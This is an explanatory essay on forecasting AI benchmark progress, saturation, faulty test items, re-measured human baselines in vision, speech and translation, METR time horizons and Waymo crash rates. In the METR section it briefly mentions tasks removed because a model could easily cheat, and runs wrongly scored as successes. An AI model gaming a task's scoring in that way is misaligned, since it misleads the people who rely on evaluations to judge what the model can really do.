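In 2022, Finnveden's *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* compared PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, with the sigmoids' predictions. Google had not published a comparable loss, so Finnveden estimated it from the model's size and training data. PaLM did better than predicted on SuperGLUE. It did worse than predicted on factual questions, passage completion and working out what a pronoun refers to. Its average was on the curve, but Finnveden treated this as weak evidence because he had weighted the benchmarks arbitrarily. A result exactly on the curve was also slightly disappointing, because training methods should have improved in two years.

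His 2023 update added PaLM 2 and GPT-4 and used newer scaling laws, which predicted more progress from the same compute. GPT-4's average was again on the curve, but OpenAI had reported scores for only four of the more than 20 benchmarks. GPT-4 beat the prediction on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, and fell short on WinoGrande and DROP, which test pronoun resolution and reading comprehension.

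Finnveden estimated then that reaching an average of 90% would take about ten times as much compute, and reaching 95% about a thousand times as much. Going from 90% to 95% would therefore take about a hundredfold increase. If a power law described that step, its exponent would be about 0.15, half the 0.3 used in the earlier illustrations.

Later scores do not test this prediction cleanly. Finnveden's average depended on the full set of benchmarks, so GPT-4's results on four of them could not show whether progress on the set slowed above 90%. He already described those four as almost saturated in 2023. Epoch AI's capabilities index still includes at least eight of the tests from his forecast, among them SuperGLUE and HellaSwag, but its scores for them come from developers' reports.

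### Predicting the top of a curve from its lower half

Epoch AI tested sigmoid forecasts more systematically in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023). The study covered 36 model sizes from 11 families, whose training compute differed by a factor of up to 100,000. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fitted a curve to the weaker models' scores and compared its predictions for the stronger models with their actual scores.

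Forecasts of overall scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, had an average error of six percentage points when extrapolating over a tenfold increase in compute. Individual tasks were harder to predict. Errors were below 10% for more than half of them, but much larger for some.

Near the top of the scale, a six-point forecasting error can be as large as the entire last stretch. If the forecast is 94%, the actual score could be 88% or 100%.

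The study also found that scores from weak models are a poor basis for forecasting far ahead. Part of the reason is mathematical. Suppose a benchmark's score follows

score = c / (1 + exp(−(x − m)))

where x is the logarithm of compute in suitable units, c is the ceiling and m is the point at which the score reaches half the ceiling. When scores are low, the formula is almost the same as c × exp(x − m). A lower ceiling then looks just like a slightly later midpoint, and a good fit cannot tell them apart. The table compares a test that has a ceiling of 100% with one where faulty keys limit scores to 80%. The midpoints are 0 and −0.22.

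| x | Score with a 100% ceiling | Score with an 80% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| −2 | 11.9% | 11.6% |
| −1 | 26.9% | 25.2% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 44.4% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 72.2% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 78.8% |

The two tests differ by less than two points until scores reach about 27%, a gap that ordinary noise would hide, but they end up 19 points apart. Finnveden avoided this problem only by fixing the ceiling of the sigmoids in advance.

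The real curve may also not be a symmetrical S. A critic of Finnveden's 2023 update argued that sigmoids extrapolate badly and recommended curves made of several joined power laws. On that view, how quickly models rise above chance may not help much in predicting how quickly they approach the maximum.

Epoch AI allowed for some of this uncertainty in its own forecast for BIG-Bench. It expected models to pass the human level of 80% at around 6 × 10²⁵ training operations, but was only 90% sure they would do so by 5 × 10²⁶, about eight times as much.

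### Forecasts for MATH and for the end of 2025

In 2021, when the best score on MATH was 6.9%, forecasters gave a median prediction of 52% for 2025. Their range ran from about 40% to 60%, although the platform's form made it hard to enter a wider one. By 2025, a model had scored 97.3% on a 500-problem subset of the benchmark, so models had covered the last stretch sooner than the forecasters expected.

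Forecasts in a later survey were more accurate. Its 421 respondents, many of them early in AI careers, predicted before or early in 2025 what the top scores on several benchmarks would be at the end of that year. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. The starting scores below include results from OpenAI's o3 model where it had raised the record.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
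|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Forecasters were furthest off on Cybench. Some expected the tasks to be hard and did not extend the existing trend. Others thought developers would avoid publishing high scores, because these might suggest a model was dangerous.

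On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches human experts, and the forecasters correctly predicted that models would pass that level. The theoretical maximum is about 1.8. A few forecasts were higher than that, probably because those forecasters had not considered the maximum.

SWE-bench Verified was the only one of the five benchmarks where the median forecast was too high. It was also the only one that started above 70%. Some forecasters reasoned that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the S-curve, so they predicted scores near 90%. They expected the failure rate to fall by more than half, from 28.3% to 12%, but it fell only to 19.1%.

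Epoch AI's reviewer doubted that faulty tasks had held the score down, because estimates put them at 5% to 10% of the benchmark and 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one model. OpenAI's audit soon found serious faults in at least 16.4% of the tasks. A model that solved every other task and none of the faulty ones would have scored 83.6%, so reaching the forecast 88% required solving some of the faulty tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6% the following April, almost exactly the forecast figure and less than four months late.

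### How much of FrontierMath was within reach

The best single-run score on FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 was 29% in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) counted the problems that any model had solved in any attempt. Lucky guesses are unlikely on this benchmark, and a somewhat better model may solve every time what a current model solves once in many tries.

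Epoch AI first ran GPT-5 on every problem 32 times. The share solved at least once rose from 29% after one run to 46% after 32, but each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, falling from 5.4 points for the first doubling to 1.5 for the last. Another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems produced no correct answers, so Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would never get past 50%.

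Adding 95 runs of other models and settings brought the total to 165 of 290 problems, or 57%. Most models solved much the same problems. The main exception was ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web and solved 14 problems that no other model did. Epoch AI estimated that, even with more repeated runs, all the models together would solve at most 70%.

That left 30% unsolved. Epoch AI had estimated at the benchmark's release that 7% of the problems were faulty, and now, to be cautious, assumed 10%. It concluded that about 20% of the problems were sound but probably out of reach. It also found believable a separate projection that a model would score 70% in the first half of 2026.

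The 2026 audit found faults in 43% of the Tiers 1–3 problems, more than four times the assumed share. If models could not match the listed answer to any faulty problem, they had solved practically every sound one at least once by October 2025. If they had matched the answers to a fifth of the faulty problems, they had solved about 85% of the sound ones. In either case, most of the problems they had not solved were faulty.

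The remaining difficulty was mainly reliability. A single run solved 29% of all the problems, or about half of the sound ones if the model got no credit on the others. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was scoring 87% on the corrected version, so the projection of 70% came true on time, but on a benchmark without the original's ceiling of about 57%.

The survey's forecasters expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. But that result could represent as much as 71% of the sound problems, so the models may have been much closer to the highest achievable score than anyone knew.

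### Where progress did slow

ImageNet is the clearest case of a standstill. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), the best score was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 points in 2022. At that rate, halving the error would take about 60 years. Wrong and incomplete labels explain much of this, as the higher scores on the multi-label version show.

Stanford HAI's researchers examined more than 50 benchmarks, found minimal progress that year on most of them, and left some out of their annual report for that reason. Progress sometimes stalled after models had already reached human level. On a test of questions about pictures, for example, the best model scored 84.3%, against a human baseline of about 80%.

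Records can also stand because organizations stop running the test, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified and Vals AI did with GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI's May 2026 essay *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* described GPQA as having had "remarkable staying power" before becoming "clearly saturated", and encouraged researchers to build different kinds of tests. Once researchers turn to other tests, the date of the last record no longer indicates how hard the next point would be to gain.

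The last stretch took more days per point on GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath Tier 4. The time needed to halve the error clearly rose only on ImageNet, after 2021. It may also have risen on GPQA Diamond after February 2026, but the whole change there amounts to one or two questions.

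## Whether claims of human parity survive better human baselines

A claim that a machine has matched people is only reliable if the people were measured well. Between 2015 and 2018, researchers claimed human-level performance in images, speech and translation, and others then measured people again or changed how judges made the comparison. Enough time has passed to see which claims held up and how long machines took to reach the new human baselines.

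### One good labeller and one poor one

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) compared two people with GoogLeNet, the model that won that year's ImageNet contest. For each picture, each of them chose five of 1,000 classes, and the answer was right if one of the five matched the label.

| | Practice pictures | Test pictures | Human error | GoogLeNet's error on the same pictures |
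|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 500 | 1,500 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Second annotator | 100 | 258 | 12.0% | 5.8% |

GoogLeNet made more errors than the first annotator, whose error rate was 5.1%, and about half as many as the second, whose rate was 12.0%. Nearly half of the second annotator's errors came from failing to notice that the right class was on the list. At least one annotator was right on all but 2.4% of the 204 pictures they both labelled, while GoogLeNet missed 4.9% of these. The human error rate therefore depends on which annotator one counts and whether one combines their answers.

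Even the 5.1% figure is imprecise. With 1,500 pictures, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.0% to 6.2%, and that range accounts only for which pictures were sampled, not for which person was tested.

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) dates the first claims of superhuman accuracy on ImageNet to early 2015. The researchers spent a year measuring human accuracy more carefully. They also allowed one guess per picture instead of five, because five guesses make some distinctions trivial. For example, ImageNet has five classes of turtle, so a model that recognises a turtle can name all five. They accepted any class that was in the picture. To identify those classes, three of the researchers reviewed 182,597 answers that 72 models had given on about 40,000 pictures. They wrote a 400-page guide to the classes and asked a dog-show judge about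 the hardest breeds.

Five of the study's authors then trained on other ImageNet pictures and labelled 2,000 test pictures over 28 days. Half of the test pictures came from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer test set whose builders closely followed ImageNet's original procedure.

| Accuracy | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the five people | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Average of the five | 95.2% | 94.6% |
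| Highest of the five | 97.3% | 96.7% |
| Best model of 2020 | 95.5% | 89.6% |

All five people were more accurate than the models of early 2015, by 3 to 9 points, so by this measure the first claims of superhuman accuracy were wrong. The best model of 2020 matched the average person on ImageNet, and its confidence interval overlapped with that of the best person. On ImageNetV2, it was less accurate than all five. The models scored 5 to 8 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, while people did about equally well on both, so how the models compared with people on ImageNet depended partly on that particular set of images.

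Memory probably did not raise the human scores much, although three of the five people had already reviewed the labels of the test pictures. Those three waited six months before starting to train for the test, and the two people who had never seen the pictures came first and third on ImageNet.

In the 2022 review by Vasudevan and colleagues, the model Greedy Soups labelled 12 more of the 1,000 ImageNet pictures correctly than the best human labeller did, though the review may have favoured the models. If machines had overtaken the best of these people by then, it took them about seven years.

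### Two human error rates for the same phone calls

In speech recognition, Microsoft and IBM measured how accurately people transcribed the same recordings and got different results. The recordings, from a test set released in 2000, have two parts. In Switchboard, strangers discuss an assigned topic by telephone, and in CallHome, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. The score is the word error rate, which is the number of words a transcript adds, omits or gets wrong, divided by the number of words in a reference transcript.

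Researchers had long cited a human error rate of 4%, but the only source for it was a "personal communication". In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) measured the rate by adding the recordings to the weekly workload of a firm that transcribes audio for Microsoft. One person transcribed each recording and another corrected the result. Microsoft did not tell the transcribers that this batch was special.

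IBM thought Microsoft's human error rate looked high and asked its own supplier for a more thorough transcription. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) describes how three transcribers with good records worked independently and a fourth checked their transcripts. IBM then used the result of the transcriber who made the fewest errors.

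| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's human transcribers, 2016 | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best human transcriber, 2017 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

The new baseline lowered the human error rate by 0.8 points on Switchboard and by 4.5 points on CallHome. Choosing the best of three people explains little of the change on CallHome, because even IBM's weakest transcriber had an error rate of 8.7% there before the fourth person's check.

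The amount of context the transcribers heard may explain more. Microsoft's transcribers heard short clips from one side of the call, as its system did. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), two Microsoft researchers who had asked IBM's team, report in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* that IBM's transcribers heard the whole conversation. IBM's best transcriber also left out far fewer words, omitting "I" 20 times and "and" 18 times on CallHome, compared with 73 and 59 times for Microsoft's transcribers.

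Microsoft measured ordinary professional work, whereas IBM's baseline was closer to the best that people can do. Stolcke and Droppo count roughly 12 to 18 passes in all by IBM's transcribers listening to the recordings. IBM could have gone further by hiring more transcribers or letting them discuss their disagreements, and Stolcke and Droppo see no obvious point at which to stop.

Developers have similar freedom on the machine side. Microsoft's 5.8% came from combining several recognisers. The best single recogniser had an error rate of 6.4%, which was worse than even Microsoft's own human baseline.

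Saon and colleagues also suspected that Switchboard was too easy for machines, because 36 of its 40 speakers appear in the training data. Stolcke and Droppo checked the other four. Microsoft's system had a higher error rate on those four speakers (7.5%) than on the rest (5.9%), but so did the human transcribers (7.7% and 6.0%). The transcribers had not trained on anyone's voice, so these four speakers were probably harder to understand.

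People and machines with similar error rates can still make different errors. People and Microsoft's system mostly got the same short words wrong, but on Switchboard the system mistook a hesitation such as "uh" for an acknowledgement such as "uh-huh" 29 times, while people made that mistake four times. "Uh" shows that the speaker wants to continue, whereas "uh-huh" invites the other person to. Even so, visitors to a speech conference who saw a human and a machine transcript side by side picked out the human one 53% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing.

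In August 2017, *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) reported an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, matching the human error rate IBM had published five months earlier. Systems did not match IBM's human error rate on CallHome until 2021, when *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021) reported 6.8% for an IBM system, along with 4.3% on Switchboard. The error rate of IBM's systems on CallHome had fallen from 10.3% in about four and a half years. At that pace, halving the error rate takes more than seven years, compared with less than ten months on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified.

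The 2021 system made more errors than people on three other sets of phone calls, for which Tüske and colleagues cite human error rates of 6.0%, 4.5% and 4.7%. They had tuned the system's settings on the set that contains Switchboard and CallHome, which may explain why it did better there.

### A corrected transcript

The reference transcript for Switchboard also contained mistakes. In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) had a linguist listen to the recordings again and correct the transcript. They also changed the scoring rules. The old rules expanded every contraction, such as "I'm" to "I am", so one misheard word could count as two errors.

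These changes to the transcript and scoring rules halved the measured error rate of an IBM research system, from 4.6% to 2.3%, although its output was the same. Two commercial services that use human transcribers had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8% on the corrected test. The linguist could consult transcripts from human transcription services but not from the machines, so any bias in the corrections probably favoured people.

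The comparison still gave the machine some advantages. IBM's system received the recordings already divided into utterances, while the human transcription services worked from whole conversations. The services also omitted more words than the machine did, and people tend to leave out stutters and other words that carry little meaning. About 97.4% of the words the services wrote were correct, against 98.1% for the machine, so the machine's lead was smaller on this measure.

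There were also more careful transcribers than the commercial services. Faria and colleagues did not rescore IBM's best transcriber from 2017, whose error rate on the old test was 5.1%. If the changes had lowered that rate by 2.3 points, as they did for IBM's system, it would have been about 2.8%. The machine would still have been ahead, but by half a point instead of two.

### Sentences and whole articles in translation

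*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, March 2018) claimed that a Microsoft system translated Chinese news as well as professional translators did. Bilingual crowd workers had rated, from 0 to 100, how accurately each translated sentence conveyed the meaning of the original. The paper defined parity as no significant difference between the machine's scores and those of human translations.

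A weak test makes this kind of parity easier to reach. Suppose judges prefer the human translation to the machine's 55% of the time. That preference is not statistically significant with 200 judgments, so the machine would be at parity, but it is significant with 400, so the machine would not be.

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) showed professional translators the same human and machine translations side by side, some as single sentences and others as whole articles. Some judges saw the Chinese original and chose the translation that conveyed its meaning better, while others saw only the translations and chose the better English. The table leaves out ties.

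| | Preferred the human translation | Preferred the machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 86 | 103 |
| Meaning, whole articles | 104 | 74 |
| Quality of English, single sentences | 106 | 66 |
| Quality of English, whole articles | 99 | 44 |

The first row is the closest to Microsoft's test and the only one without a significant difference. Using professional judges was therefore not enough to overturn the claim about meaning. The judges preferred the human translation on meaning only when they saw whole articles. They preferred it on the quality of the English, which Microsoft had not asked its raters about, even when they saw single sentences.

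Some translation errors are visible only when sentences are read together. In one article about an app, the human translator always gave the app's name as "WeChat Move the Car", but the machine translated the name as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Each name might pass in a sentence by itself, but a reader of the article would not know that they referred to the same app. The system translated one sentence at a time, so it could not keep the name consistent.

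The judges often disagreed with one another. Their agreement ranged from 0.13 to 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But random disagreement tends to hide preferences, so it probably didn't produce the clear preferences in the last three rows.

Machine translations have since overtaken many of the human translations that researchers use as references. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examines evaluations in which annotators marked the errors in human and machine translations for WMT, an annual machine translation conference. A human translation ranked first in five of the six language pairs it covers from 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three from 2024. For Chinese to English, the human translation came 12th out of 16 in 2023, five years after Microsoft's claim.

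That ranking shows how good one particular translation was. It may not have been a strong one, and a better translator might still have beaten the machines. Annotators found at least one error in 87% of its segments, compared with 30% for the Hebrew-English translation of the same year. Hassan and colleagues had already warned that some reference translations were remarkably poor, partly because the hired translators used online translation software. The choice of translator can also change the ranking. In 2024, WMT included two human translations from English to German, which came 6th and 9th out of 19.

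### Several human lines for the same test

Newer tests also have more than one human score. GPQA has three expert scores: 65% and 74% on the full set, and just under 70% on the Diamond questions for experts recruited by OpenAI.

The original experts' answers cannot provide a fair baseline for GPQA Diamond, because it includes only questions that at least one of the two experts answered correctly. If both experts were right on half of these questions and only one was right on the rest, their average score would be 75%, but they might do much worse on new questions of the same kind. OpenAI avoided this problem by testing new people.

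New experts should do better on Diamond than on the full set, since the filter removed many faulty questions. Their score of just under 70% suggests that they differed from the original experts or worked under different conditions.

The disagreement over GPQA's human baseline soon stopped mattering because OpenAI's o1 passed all three expert figures in September 2024. Four months earlier, the best model had scored about 50%.

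The human baselines are further apart on ARC-AGI-2, a newer version of the ARC-AGI puzzles. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the test, ordinary people score 60% on average. Yet each puzzle was solved by at least two people within two attempts, so the group as a whole could be said to score 100%. A model that scored 75% would be well above the average person but well below the group.

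The group's perfect score does not require exceptional people. If ten people try each puzzle and each has a 60% chance of solving it, at least two will succeed on 99.8% of the puzzles. Matching the group is therefore a higher standard for a model than matching any one member, because the group's score combines many people's best results.

### How far the human line moved

| Claim | Result of the new comparison | When machines reached the new line |
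|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2015 | All five people 3 to 9 points above the models of early 2015 | 2020 for the average person, about 2022 for the best |
| Switchboard, 2016 | Human error of 5.1% instead of 5.9% | August 2017 |
| CallHome, 2016 | Human error of 6.8% instead of 11.3% | 2021 |
| Chinese-English news, 2018 | Human translation preferred in 58% of judgments on meaning, for whole articles | By 2023, but against a possibly weak translation |

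All four claims failed against the new comparison, but the delay before machines caught up ranged from less than a year to about seven years. Much of the delay depended on how far the new comparison had raised the standard. To match the human error rate IBM measured, Microsoft's system had to cut its errors by about an eighth on Switchboard and by more than a third on CallHome.

These four cases probably overstate how often a careful baseline raises the estimate of human performance. Researchers are more likely to repeat a measurement when they doubt a claim of parity. Saon and colleagues began their study because the human error rate Microsoft reported looked too high, and Läubli and colleagues state that they assumed professional translators were still better than machines. A baseline that overstated human performance would attract less attention, because nobody would have announced that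 a machine had matched it.

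## How reliable a system must be to count as human-level

The parity claims above compared error rates on single pictures, words or translations. Many jobs consist of a long series of steps, and one uncorrected mistake can spoil the result. A small error rate per step can therefore mean a high failure rate for the whole job.

### How small errors multiply

If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds with probability pⁿ.

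| Success rate per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Longest job completed at least half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% | 6 steps |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 692 steps |

Raising the success rate per step from 50% to 95% removes nine tenths of the errors, but the chance of completing a 20-step job rises only from one in a million to 36%. Raising the rate from 95% to 99% increases that chance to 82%, so someone who needs the whole job done gains more from those four points than from the previous 45. Each halving of the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of job that a system can complete half the time. Each of Karpathy's nines, a tenfold cut in the error rate, makes that length about ten times as long.

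The formula underestimates how often an agent succeeds if the agent notices and repairs its mistakes. An agent that makes five mistakes in 100 steps but repairs four does as well as one that makes a single mistake and never checks. Repair works best when something reveals the error, such as a program crash, but an agent that misreads its instructions at the start may never notice.

Mistakes cluster in particular tasks. Suppose a system gets every step right in 95% of 20-step tasks and every step wrong in the other 5%. Its success rate per step is 95%, and it completes 95% of the tasks. If its mistakes were independent across steps, the same success rate per step would mean completing only about 36% of them.

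Repeated runs of the same task show similar clustering. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always solves about a third of these tasks, never solves another third, and has mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent. An overall success rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean a 50% chance on each task, and retrying a failed task often won't help.

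### Measuring tasks in human time

METR expresses a system's time horizon in human working time, so it has to find out how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the task as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so two successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR compares these people to new hires or freelancers because they don't know the project beforehand. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid measurements for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

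Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a failure. In a note on its statistical assumptions, METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to the results, which can be written as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's length, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the S-shaped curve of item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

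horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. A model with a "12-hour" horizon thus fails about one in five tasks that take a person a little over an hour. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the 50% horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. If the 80% horizon grows at the same rate, it will reach 12 hours about 14 months after the 50% horizon did.

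Even the 50% figure is very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left few failures to show where its ability ends. Only 31 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. METR's Joel Becker told Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to eight or 20. (METR later corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the estimate to 12.)

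Equal proportional increases in the horizon also don't always reflect equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI models. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### Why METR gives no 99% horizon

The formula gives a horizon for any success rate, including 99%, but the result depends heavily on a few failures. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them. METR chooses the curve that makes the observed results most probable, and one failure with a predicted probability of one in a thousand lowers a curve's likelihood as much as ten failures with a predicted probability of one in two each. A few such failures on short tasks therefore flatten the whole curve.

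To test how much failures on short tasks affect the curve, METR refitted it for Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better. The table extends both curves to higher success rates.

| Success rate | Horizon from the real results | Horizon if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes |
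|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 9 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour 10 minutes | just over 2 hours |
| 90% | 18 minutes | about 50 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes | about 25 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds | about 4 minutes |

The change cut the 50% horizon by a quarter but made the 99% horizon about 12 times as long. Neither figure in the last row measures what the model can do reliably.

Measuring 99% reliability directly would take far more data than METR's 228 tasks provide. Even for tasks of a single length, a system would need about 300 independent attempts without a failure to show that it succeeds at least 99% of the time. METR's tasks range from a few seconds to about 30 hours, and repeated attempts at the same task are not independent.

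Broken tasks also limit how high a system can score. In January 2026, METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or a model could easily cheat. If 2% of the short tasks are still impossible to pass, even a perfect system cannot reach 99% on them.

Faulty scoring can also make a model look more reliable than it is. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

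METR expects time horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons, which have followed very similar trends. That is a reasonable guess about the rate of growth, but we can't use it to work out how long the 99% horizon is today.

### Longer tasks and real research work

In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It published new results on November 20. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of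 Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Data from inside AI companies suggest much shorter horizons for everyday research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the companies' figures with METR's trend at 80% success. Extending that trend to September 2026 gives a horizon of 26.7 hours. This is 133 times Naam's central estimate for work at OpenAI, which would therefore be about 12 minutes.

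The 26.7-hour figure is extrapolated from Epoch AI's capabilities index, so the extrapolation could account for part of the gap. Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, a system would have to complete all the others to reach 80%.

### A dispute over 95% and 99% trend lines

In an online discussion of METR's results, one participant plotted trend lines for 80%, 95% and 99% success. For each of six models, the participant read the horizons at these levels from a smoothed curve and calculated the ratio of each to the model's 50% horizon. The participant then averaged the ratios for each level across the models and used them to place the lines below METR's 50% trend.

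Another participant replied that METR's tasks probably contain too many wrong labels and ambiguous instructions for success rates of 95% or more to be meaningful, though a rate of 80% probably is. The participant also questioned the comparison with people, who don't normally aim for such high reliability, and said researchers should test experts who have been told to keep checking until they are very confident, give the AI similar instructions, and ideally improve the tasks until the experts pass more than 95% of them. The participant expected a 95% line to understate AI progress without such a baseline.

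METR's refit for Opus 4.6 suggests that using smoothed curves and averaging six models doesn't deal with most of the noise, although the participant who had plotted the lines thought it did. The odd failures change the curve itself, and averaging doesn't help if all six models fail the same broken tasks. With the horizon doubling every 131 days, the 99% line would be about four years behind the 50% line under one fit for Opus 4.6 and about two and a half years behind under the other.

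The person who plotted the lines agreed that 99% success did not put a system one point short of human level, since people might succeed less than 90% or even 80% of the time on some tasks.

METR's data do not provide the baseline requested in the reply, because METR tells its human testers to work quickly and excludes their failures from the task times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for those failures, which raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. METR also mentions research suggesting that people fail even trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. At those rates, a person who never checked their work would complete 20 steps 82% to 90% of the time.

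Asking people to be more careful would probably raise their success rate, but they would also take longer. An AI's time horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, so it would lengthen even if the AI's performance had not changed.

### Driving, where people rarely fail

Human drivers set a much higher standard. They had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles in a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), which means people drive 99.9996% of miles without such a crash. A car that managed 99.99% would crash about 25 times as often.

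The percentage also depends on whether reliability is measured per year or per mile. At the same crash rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year has no police-reported crash in about 95% of years, or in about 99.9996% of miles. A required success rate therefore means little without defining what counts as one attempt.

In the same study, the driverless taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, had 1.28 comparable crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) put the difference from human drivers at 68% for the same areas and years. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

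At that rate, Waymo's cars had about 64 crashes, so the uncertainty from chance alone puts the reduction between roughly 60% and 76%. The result also depends on the researchers' judgement. Companies must report many minor incidents that a human driver would never report to the police, so the researchers read the descriptions and decided which ones a reasonable person would have reported. They classed only 22% of the incidents involving highly automated vehicles as reportable or possibly reportable. Waymo would have needed about three times as many reportable crashes to match the human rate.

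The gap varied by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. These results apply only to the places where Waymo operates. The human average also includes drunk and tired drivers, so a careful driver may be safer than that average.

Peer-reviewed research supports this. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a comparison covering 56.7 million driverless miles in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction among the 11 crash types was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. An earlier comparison, over 7.1 million miles, found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury.

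Insurance claims avoid some of the problems with crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers overall. The choice of human baseline made little difference, since the reductions were still 86% and 90% compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have modern driver-assistance systems.

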